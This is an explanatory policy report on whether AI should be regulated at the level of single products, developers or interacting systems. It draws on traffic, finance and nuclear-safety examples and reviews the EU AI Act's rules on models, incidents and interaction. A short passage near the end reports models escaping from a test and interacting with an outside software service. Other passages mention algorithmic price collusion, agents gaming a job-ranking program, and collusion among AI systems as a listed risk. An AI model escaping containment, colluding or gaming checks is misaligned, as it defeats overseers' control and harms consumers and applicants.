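# Regulating individual AI products compared with regulating the systems they form together

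## What is the difference between regulating a product and regulating a system?

Governments can regulate a risky technology in two broad ways. They can set requirements for each product, such as a car or a piece of software, and judge it by itself. They can also set rules for what happens when many products with different owners share a road, a market or a network. Lawmakers now face this choice for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI programs from different companies have begun to interact.

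### A car and a junction

A new car sold in the United States has to meet federal safety standards, including standards for crashes and brakes. In the brake test set out in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), a driver lines the car up in the centre of a test lane, on a surface of known grip and with the brakes already warm, and makes six stops from 100 km/h. The car passes if it stops within 70 metres at least once.

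Now suppose that a thousand of these cars arrive every hour in one lane of a junction with traffic lights. How many get through depends on two quantities. One is the saturation flow, the rate at which a queue moves off while the light is green. Engineering notes from the University of Idaho give it as 3,600 divided by the gap, in seconds, between one car and the next. The other is the share of the signal cycle for which the lane has a green light. The lane's capacity *c* is the two multiplied together:

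*c* = *s* × (*g* / *C*)

Here *s* is the saturation flow, *g* the green time and *C* the length of the whole cycle. NCHRP's *Signalized Intersection Analysis Methodology*, a guide from a US highway research programme, gives a usual starting value for *s* of 1,750 cars an hour, or one car about every two seconds. If the light is green half the time, 875 of the thousand cars arriving each hour get through, and the queue grows by the other 125. Clearing all thousand would take a green light for 57 per cent of the cycle, and the crossing street would lose the extra time.

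A queue can form at a junction even when every car in it has passed its brake test. Stopping distance is not in the formula for the queue, so shortening the queue requires changing the timing of the lights or limiting the traffic that enters. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) therefore treats signal design as key to both the safety and the efficiency of a junction. Brake tests are still needed, because good signals do not help a driver whose brakes fail.

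### Three objects of regulation

A rule about AI can target a product, a developer or a system. *Product-level regulation* tests, approves or recalls one model, device or application, judged by itself. For example, a law might require a program that sorts job applications to pass a bias test before any employer uses it. *Developer-level regulation* binds a whole company, whatever it makes. A law might require every company that spends more than a certain sum on AI research to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic misuse. *System-level regulation* targets the behaviour of many products and operators as they interact. A rule might require an online marketplace to register every AI program that bids there, cap the number of bids per minute, and suspend trading if prices move too fast. The marketplace, the programs and the people behind them form an *interacting system*.

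A rule can regulate something other than what triggers it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models above a certain amount of training computation, but the developer would have had to write the safety plan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use the bill as their main example of a badly chosen trigger. OpenAI's small model o1-mini could outperform many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. They would rather have the law apply to companies based on, for instance, their annual spending on AI research. Their term "entity-based regulation" means the same as developer-level regulation.

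The policy researcher Brundage reaches a similar view for different reasons in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*. A company can run a dangerous model internally and never sell it, so a review that begins with a product launch never takes place. A company can also cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that behaved differently during tests, and an examiner who looks only at the product may not find out.

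However, a developer-level rule still covers only one company at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Similarly, responsible conduct by each company does not guarantee that their systems will be safe together.

### The tools of each

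Product regulation starts from a standard, a written requirement that someone can check. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal agency for vehicle safety. Someone must then establish that the product complies. Under *self-certification*, the maker does this. Car manufacturers certify their own cars, without NHTSA's approval before sale. They must use "reasonable care" and risk a civil penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation. Under *approval before sale*, which the vehicle trade calls type approval, an authority must be satisfied that the product complies before it can be sold.

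The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' group, describes the American method as "trust-but verify" because NHTSA can take any new car from a dealer's lot and test it. The group also reports that many carmakers find this stricter than type approval, though this claim deserves some caution because the group represents carmakers. Both methods miss some faults, which are then handled through recalls. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must notify owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge, even if no standard exists for the equipment.

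The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, borrows heavily from product regulation. It includes conformity assessment (showing that a high-risk product meets the Act's requirements), the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and recall, which for software can mean disabling it.

Developer-level tools regulate a company's conduct. In a required safety plan, the company states how it will look for dangers in its models and what it will do about them. Auditors check whether the company kept to the plan, and the authorities learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong. By August 2026 three US states had enacted laws on such plans for developers of the most advanced models, according to the policy group ARI (2026). These tools can cover matters that no product test would, such as the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders, both of which Ball and Ramakrishnan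 mention. Brundage adds that companies revise their safety policies much less often than their products, so an overstretched inspector has less to keep up with.

System-level tools govern a shared space. Operating rules set who may do what and when, as a traffic signal does, and capacity limits restrict the load on the network. Monitoring, stress tests and emergency powers are easiest to see in finance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) describes all three. In 2010 Congress created a council of regulators to watch for threats to the financial system as a whole. The central bank runs stress tests to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe downturn. Emergency powers allow officials to take over a failing financial firm and wind it down if an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger others.

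Although these powers look strong on paper, the council can recommend action to a regulator but cannot order it, and by January 2023 it had used its formal power to recommend only once. Nobody had yet used the wind-down power for financial firms. Unlike a brake standard, a system-level rule depends on a body that can observe the whole system and has the authority to act on what it finds.

### Two misleading terms

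In the EU AI Act, an "AI system" is a single product. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of terms, defines it as any machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Under this definition, a hundred chatbots from a hundred companies, all bargaining with one another, are a hundred AI systems, and Article 3 has no term for the group. Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, but the provider considers that interaction from the standpoint of its own product.

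Brundage uses "system" in the same narrow sense, to mean a model together with the filters and access controls around it. So when AI policy specialists say that attention has moved "from models to systems", they usually mean from part of a product to the whole product.

The term "systemic risk" is more likely to mislead, because its two meanings hardly overlap. The financial meaning comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which three international financial bodies, the IMF, BIS and FSB, wrote for the G20 governments after the financial crisis. It is the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services and could seriously harm the rest of the economy. This definition reflects the observation that each firm has reason to manage its own risks but little reason to consider how they affect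 everyone else.

In the AI Act, by contrast, a systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a large effect on the EU market or on society. This definition would cover the danger of such a model helping a terrorist make a pathogen, even if every bank and network kept working normally. If thousands of less capable shopping programs jammed the payment system and halted trade, only the financial definition would apply.

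### Models, applications and agents

An AI *model* consists of an architecture, which is a design for a computation, and the parameters, the numbers that training has fixed within it. An *application* is a model plus whatever makes it usable, at the least an interface for input and output. ChatGPT is an application; the model underneath it is one component. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, drew the line in about this place after going through more than 80 official and technical documents and screening 896 academic papers. (Their word for the application is "AI system", as in the Act.)

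The distinction between a product and a system can determine who is liable. A Chinese court convicted AlienChat's developers of producing obscene material. It did not blame the app's underlying model, because components of the app had led the model to produce the material.

An *AI agent* is an application that carries out tasks by taking actions, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The user sets the goal and leaves the agent to choose how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can include enlisting other AI programs and making payments. An agent told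 to book a trip might compare fares, ask an airline's customer-service agent a question and pay for the ticket.

Agents of different firms come into contact in the ordinary course of their work. They can buy and sell on the same online marketplaces. Consumers' agents have started to use customer services that companies built for people, and programming agents edit code that somebody else's agent will later read and change. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, so agents can interact through a shared document or calendar without conversing. Agents are also easy to adopt. Suppliers of office software build them into their products, and a private person can run a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw without approval from a compliance department.

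Systems of interacting AI agents were at an early stage in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and those that let agents deal with the public limited them to narrow tasks.

How much control anyone has over contact between agents depends on where it happens. Inside one company, management can set the rules for every agent. On a shared platform, the terms of participation can bind everyone who joins, but on the open internet there may be no common rules. Knowledge is also divided. Reed and colleagues observe that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers know how they will use it but may never learn of the weaknesses.

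### Emphasis and order

Hardly anyone wants to regulate only one of the three objects. Ball and Ramakrishnan still see a role for rules on models and their uses, and Brundage would still have outsiders assess individual products. Nearly every mature field has rules for both the parts and the whole. People disagree about which rules should matter most and which should come first.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) contends that the AI Act's categories, which rest on a product's intended use and a model's training computation, suit agents badly because agents' risks keep changing after sale. It recommends more attention to the tools, permissions and surroundings that shape what an agent does. Reid and colleagues go further, arguing that when a failure cannot be traced to any one agent, governance has to be directed at the agents as a group. The case for putting products first is more practical.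 A product rule applies to a specific party, and a product can be tested before anyone is harmed. The Congressional Research Service notes that system-level regulation relies on officials spotting a threat in time, which they did not do before the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

Either kind of regulation can come first. The first American speed limit dates from 1901, according to *Towards guardrails, not guidelines* (2026), an essay by the AI company Imbue on the car as a precedent, while NHTSA dates the first federal vehicle safety standards to 1967. For part of the time between, carmakers insisted that safer driving was mainly the government's job, through better roads, licensing and traffic management. An appeal to "the system" can therefore be a manufacturer's way of avoiding rules for its own product. In American finance the order was reversed, and supervision of individual firms was long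 established before Congress created a council for the whole financial system.

This report compares AI with roads, finance and electricity because in each of these fields separately owned parts depend on a shared network, and regulators have decades of experience with rules for both the parts and the network. Regulators also divided the work between the two kinds of rule differently in each field, so the results can be compared.

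## How can parts that each pass their tests form a system that fails?

A *composition failure* occurs when a system fails even though every part meets its own standard. The queue of roadworthy cars at a junction is a mild example. More serious failures can arise in at least four ways. Products can magnify one another's reactions, sensible individual choices can add up to a bad overall result, many products can depend on the same thing, and one failure can cause others. Better product tests would catch only some of these problems.

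### Amplification along a chain

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car in front gets too close. Suppose the first car in a line slows by 6 mph. The system in the next car reacts slightly late, so it brakes slightly harder to restore the gap. If each car slows by 1.1 times as much as the one ahead, the tenth car behind the leader slows by 6 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 15.6 mph. With a factor of 0.9, it would slow by only about 2 mph. Engineers call a line of cars *string stable* if a disturbance shrinks as it moves down the line.

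A car can behave well behind one other car and still make a long line unstable. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, show this with a simple model, in which a car adjusts its speed to suit the gap ahead. Behind a leader at constant speed, the car always settles at the right distance, however slowly it responds. The line is string stable only if

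*T* ≥ 2*τ*

Here *T* is the time gap, in seconds, that the car tries to keep from the car ahead, and *τ* is the time it needs to adjust its speed. A car with *T* = 1.5 seconds and *τ* = 1 second would pass a test behind a steady leader, but a line of such cars would magnify disturbances.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) found this weakness in cars on the market. The researchers tested seven 2018 models from two makes, recording over 1,200 miles of driving in which one test car, with its cruise control on, followed a lead car that changed speed in a set pattern. They had no access to the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a mathematical model to each car's speeds and gaps and calculated whether the car would magnify a disturbance. All seven cars would, at both the shortest and the longest following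 distance a driver can select.

The team then lined up seven identical cars behind a leader travelling at 50 mph, which quickly slowed to 44. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph for the leader to 25 mph for the last car, a factor of about 1.23 per car. Although nothing in any of the cars had broken, the last car fell below its cruise control's minimum operating speed, so the system switched off and the driver took over.

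However, some disturbances die out even in a moderately long line of string-unstable cars, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019). Human drivers also magnify disturbances. In one experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues review, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues point out that commercial systems might still magnify disturbances less than people do. But tests of ten more cars in Hungary in 2021 also found instability, and Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems often do worse than human drivers. In September 2026, *SSP-DMGTimeNet*, a paper on predicting the movement of lines of vehicles, still described the systems on sale as not necessarily string stable.

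Korbmacher and colleagues blame the manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond. The buyer enjoys the comfort, but drivers further back have to brake harder. A longer gap helps, but increasing it from two seconds to three means a lane carries a third fewer cars. Cars that signal their braking to one another by radio can avoid this trade-off. In one series of tests, they followed at 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary systems. A driver gets this benefit only if the car ahead has a compatible radio.

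Amplification is the easiest composition failure for product regulation to address. Gunter and colleagues found the instability by testing only two cars at a time, and the line of eight confirmed it, so a regulator could limit how much any new car may magnify a slowdown. This limit would be a *system-derived product rule*, a requirement on each product calculated from what the whole network needs. It would need a safety margin, because the fitted model predicted too mild a slowdown, in which the last car's cruise control would have stayed on.

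### Sensible choices with a bad total

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city centre every morning, through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. The drivers split evenly, and everyone's trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

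The authorities now open a link from A to B that is free and so short that it takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it takes the narrow road to A, crosses to B and takes the other narrow road into the city. That trip takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others copy it. When all 4,000 have switched, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and everyone's trip takes 80, which is 15 minutes longer than before the link opened. A driver who went back to either of the old routes would take even longer, 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

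The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. The effect depends on how much traffic there is. With the numbers above, the link shortens journeys when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, lengthens them when there are between 3,000 and 9,000, and stands empty when there are more. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report the same pattern for Braess's original example and stress that the paradox requires drivers to choose their own routes. A central controller minimising total travel time could not do worse with an extra road, since the controller could leave it empty.

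The paradox may have occurred in reverse in several cities. Stuttgart built a new street to relieve congestion in its centre. Traffic got worse, then improved after the city closed the street. In New York, traffic flowed better on the day in 1990 when officials closed 42nd Street. These cases are suggestive at best, because nobody can hold the number of drivers constant in a real city and, as Nagurney and Nagurney note, many of the accounts come from the popular press.

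No test of a single product would reveal this problem. An inspector could find that the new road is sound, every car is safe and every navigation app finds the fastest route. Making the apps more accurate would only move drivers onto the new road sooner. Authorities can instead change drivers' choices by closing the new road, or by charging a toll on each road equal to the cost of the delay that one more driver causes everyone else. Nagurney and Nagurney show that with such tolls, drivers who look after their own interests choose the routes that a central controller would have picked.

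AI agents that choose among shared resources on behalf of different users face the same problem as these drivers. Reid and colleagues list it among the failures that can occur even when one organisation controls every agent, since agents with separate goals can each act rationally and together produce a poor result for the organisation.

### Common exposure

If 100 AI agents each fail on 1 per cent of days, an average of one fails per day. This may be only a nuisance if the failures are spread out, but a disaster if the agents all fail on the same days.

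Suppose first that the failures are independent, so that one agent's failure says nothing about the others. The probability that exactly *k* of the 100 fail on a given day is then

*P*(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of 100. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives a probability of about 8 in 100 million that ten or more fail together. That would happen roughly once in 36,000 years. Now suppose instead that all the agents run on the same model and fail only when it does. *Common exposure*, the dependence of many parts on one thing, then makes all 100 fail together on three or four days a year.

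| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given agent fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which at least one agent fails | 63% | 1% |
| Days on which ten or more agents fail | 0.000008% | 1% |

A product test measures only the top row, so it gives the same result in both cases. A simple count of incidents could even be misleading, because the independent agents cause an incident somewhere on most days, while those with the shared fault can run for months without one.

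This matters even when the agents are not identical. If only a tenth of each agent's failures come from the shared model, all 100 still fail together on one day in a thousand, or about once every three years. Reid and colleagues call the AI version of this problem "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The same problem has occurred in electricity grids, when many devices with the same protective setting disconnected at once.

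Finding out whether different products could fail from the same cause requires knowing what each one depends on, or comparing the dates on which they failed. A company that sells one agent normally has neither kind of information about its competitors' agents. The harm from a shared failure depends partly on what the agents do. If 100 agents that recommend films all fail on the same day, it hardly matters, but if the agents approve payments for 100 banks, customers may have no other bank that can process their payments.

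### Contagion

Failures can also spread from one part to another. Let *R* be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure then causes *R* others, which cause *R*² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

as long as *R* is below 1. The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when *R* is 0.9 and 20 when *R* is 0.95. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. In practice a cascade may still die out early by luck, and it must stop when no parts are left to fail.

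Imagine a company in which each AI agent passes its work on to five others, and in which faulty work makes the agent that receives it fail one time in ten. *R* is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a single fault leads to two failures on average. The company then connects each agent to nine others. *R* rises to 0.9, and the average outcome is ten failures. With one more connection per agent, *R* reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives any limit. No agent has changed in the meantime, and a test would show that each still fails on one faulty input in ten. (The calculation assumes a large network in which faults seldom reach the same agent twice.)

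Either kind of regulation can reduce *R*. If developers made their agents twice as good at rejecting faulty work, *R* with nine connections would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the expected total number of failures would fall from ten to fewer than two. A limit of four or five connections per agent would have about the same effect. However, only someone who knows the number of connections can tell how good each agent has to be.

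Contagion and common exposure can look alike from outside, since both can make many parts fail within a short time, but they need different remedies. Disconnecting agents from one another stops contagion but does not fix a fault in a model they all use. Both problems can also occur together. For example, many banks may own the same assets, and one bank's forced selling can lower the value of what the others hold.

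### When parts can be judged alone

Testing products one at a time often works well, though it would be almost useless if every product affected every other. The social scientist Herbert Simon explained why it works in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), with the example of a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

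Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. A regulator of a nearly decomposable industry could test each product separately and monitor a few totals, such as the overall load on a network.

Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thought the property common in nature and society. He explained this partly by the fact that a person can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many others they can affect at once. Software does not have this limit. Simon also observed that telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances, which makes physical distance a weaker guide to which parts affect each other. For both reasons, a network of AI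 agents may be less decomposable than a human organisation that does the same work.

Parts can also fail together because of a common exposure. If one boiler heats the whole building, good walls between the rooms do not help when it breaks down. Simon met a similar difficulty in economics, where consumers are strongly linked to nearly every industry, and he had to adjust his concept to include them. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, raises another problem, non-linear effects, in which a small cause can have a disproportionate result. In contagion, for example, when *R* is close to 1, a slightly stronger link between parts can make the difference between a small incident and a very large one.

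Simon's test is about the strength of the links between parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, is more concerned with whether anyone has time to intervene. He calls a system *tightly coupled* if its processes cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order and it has little slack, and *complex* if its parts can interact in ways that the designers did not foresee. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex, but a colleague can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision, so it is loosely coupled. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a "normal accident", which no amount of care could have prevented.

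His main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. Four things went wrong, one of them in a newly installed safety device. The other three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the four failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse.

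Perrow's distinction suggests that speed matters in AI systems as well as connections. Agents that draft documents for an employee to read the next day are loosely coupled, because the employee can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. Agents that trade with one another within seconds are tightly coupled, even if each is just as reliable.

### Is Perrow too pessimistic?

Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign some dangerous systems. The main objection is that he underestimated what engineers can do. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his account of what makes systems dangerous and his point that backup devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium fitted inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke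 off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they argue that backups are the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts.

Air traffic control is their best example. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, restrict how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keep enough distance between aircraft that someone can correct a mistake in time. Perrow makes the same observation about separation rules, and the redesign he recommends for dangerous systems is largely to simplify them and loosen their coupling. The two sides therefore disagree less about the remedy than about how often it can be used without giving up too much, since tight coupling usually serves a purpose, such as speed or efficiency.

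Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. The vagueness is a serious problem for a regulator, who cannot enforce a limit on "coupling" without a way to measure it. Perrow agrees that the category is small. He says that failures of single components are vastly more common, and he does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. This is a point in favour of product regulation, since failures of single components cause most accidents even in the industries that worried Perrow most.

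Air traffic control also shows that rules for a system and tests for its parts can support each other. The requirement to keep aircraft apart is a system-level rule, and it makes the safety of each aircraft depend less on the others. The better the separation, the more an inspector can learn about a flight's safety by examining the aircraft alone.

### How combination can add safety

Parts that look inadequate when tested alone can also form a system that is safer than any of them. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, discusses a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The researchers behind the test had judged current models unsafe for laboratories, because none identified more than 70 per cent of the hazards. Radpour objects that a model would usually work alongside a person. If the person notices 80 per cent of hazards and the model 70 per cent,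 and if their errors are independent, both miss a hazard in only

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6 per cent of cases. The person alone would miss 20 per cent. For a tired researcher on a night shift who notices only half, the model would cut the misses from 50 per cent to 15.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the person and the model miss hazards independently. If the model notices only hazards that the person would have noticed anyway, the pair still misses 20 per cent. The person may also pay less attention once the model is there. With the numbers above, the gain disappears if the person's own detection rate falls from 80 to about 33 per cent. Radpour recognises the danger of relying on AI uncritically, but expects that a model in an advisory role will mostly make different errors from a person, because it does not get tired or grow used to a hazard. In one clinical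 study that Radpour cites, doctors' rate of diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 per cent when they had support from AI.

The case for using a second AI model as the checker is weaker. Two models with similar training may miss the same hazards, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents which review one another's work tend to reinforce errors and reach a false consensus. Safety tests of each model separately would not show whether this happens. Testing for it would require giving both models the same cases and counting how often both get the same case wrong.

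## Do today's AI laws regulate models, developers or systems?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States regulate individual products, the most capable models, or the companies that develop those models. None focuses mainly on what happens when AI from many firms interacts. The EU AI Act comes closest, since it requires some companies to consider how their product behaves alongside others.

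### The EU AI Act as a product law

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The second covers high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and controlling safety functions in transport. The two lower levels carry light duties or none.

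Under the Act, a company that develops a program to rank job applicants is a *provider*, and an employer that uses the program is a *deployer*. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk area, so the provider must manage the program's risks, document how it works, make it possible for a person to oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The provider then carries out the conformity assessment itself, as providers do for most of the listed uses, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. If the program later proves dangerous, a national authority can order a recall.

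This scheme works best for products with one purpose. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, but a general-purpose agent could both rank job applicants, a high-risk use, and book flights. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission proposed treating such a product as high-risk unless the provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those uses remained feasible and foreseeable.

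The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed them by more than a year. The Act's main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
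| December 2026 | The ninth ban, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

The part of the Act that most resembles car regulation is therefore still untested.

### Separate duties for the most capable models

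Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations. A model that can write software, translate and plan holidays has no single intended use, so they needed another way to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. They chose training computation. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, in its own sense of the term, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate this number as

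*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold.

This formula does not depend on how many copies of the model run afterwards or what they connect to. However, the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include reach, with 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a benchmark. This is the closest the Act comes to measuring shared exposure to one model, but it is a rough measure because it doesn't cover what those users do with the model.

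Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, deliberately attack the models to expose weaknesses, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025). A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties in detail, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

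Under the Code, every provider must examine at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The provider must test the model in conditions close to real use, including with the tools that would turn it into an agent. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if not, it must restrict or withhold the model.

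Some of the Code is about the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which providers must decide who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who checks that these arrangements work. Providers must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". These duties would apply even to a company whose model was perfectly safe. The EU therefore already has developer-level rules within a law based on product safety.

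### Where the Act reaches interaction

Rules on interaction are scattered through the Act and the Code. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise "due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting data on a high-risk system after sale and, "where relevant", to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The Code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that providers of the most capable models should consider.

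Job applicants might start using AI agents to write their applications, and the agents might discover which phrases the program that ranks applicants favors. Soon nearly every application would contain those phrases, and the program could no longer tell strong candidates from weak ones. Article 72 gives the provider a reason to look for this problem, and Article 15 gives it a reason to make the program harder to fool.

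But an agent that writes applications is probably not a high-risk system, so its maker has no matching duty. If ten companies sell ranking programs, each studies only its own, and no authority is responsible for examining the job market as a whole. The words "where relevant" also let the provider initially decide whether to look at all.

Under the Code, a provider has more to do because it has to consider interaction between models before releasing its own. It can run copies of its model against one another in a simulated market and check whether they start to fix prices. It can also rent access to a competitor's current model and include it in the test, but it cannot test the version that the competitor will release next month.

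### Incidents with several causes

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, but it is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

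Lawmakers told the Commission to issue guidance on this duty by August 2025, but it published only a draft, in September. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) invited comments until 7 November, and no final version seems to have followed. Under the original timetable, Article 73 itself starts to apply in August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, and the requirements for those now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear what providers have to report in the meantime.

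*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance assumes one system causes an incident on one occasion. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without explicit coordination. The paper recommends that the guidance recognise that harm can come from interaction and can build up over many small events. It also recommends a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, because each provider may see only part of the problem.

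The draft does cover some incidents that involve more than one system. The Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). If a program misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the program's provider has to report the incident. The same reasoning should apply if another company's AI agent acts on the mistake, so the rule can handle a chain of events that starts with an identifiable fault.

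The fuel market is a harder case because every algorithm may have worked as its owner wished. New guidance could do little about it, because fuel pricing is not one of the Act's high-risk areas and higher petrol prices are difficult to fit into its list of serious harms. That list consists of death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Covering such cases would probably require an amendment to the Act.

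Even so, Article 73 could help officials to detect common exposure. National authorities must immediately pass every serious incident on to the Commission, which could then notice if five competing products failed on the same day. However, where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, as they do for much critical infrastructure, only breaches of fundamental rights go through Article 73, so a power failure involving AI might not appear in the Commission's files on AI incidents.

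A separate duty in Article 55, already in force, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's published template for these reports. The duty depends on companies reporting their own incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped from a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

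### The "artifact-centric" critique

The most thorough criticism of the Act's design is in *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt. They call the design "artifact-centric", meaning that its rules attach to separate models and systems, and argue that such rules will probably miss risks that appear only when agents work in real settings. They say the Act tacitly assumes that a product has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and everyone's role is clear.

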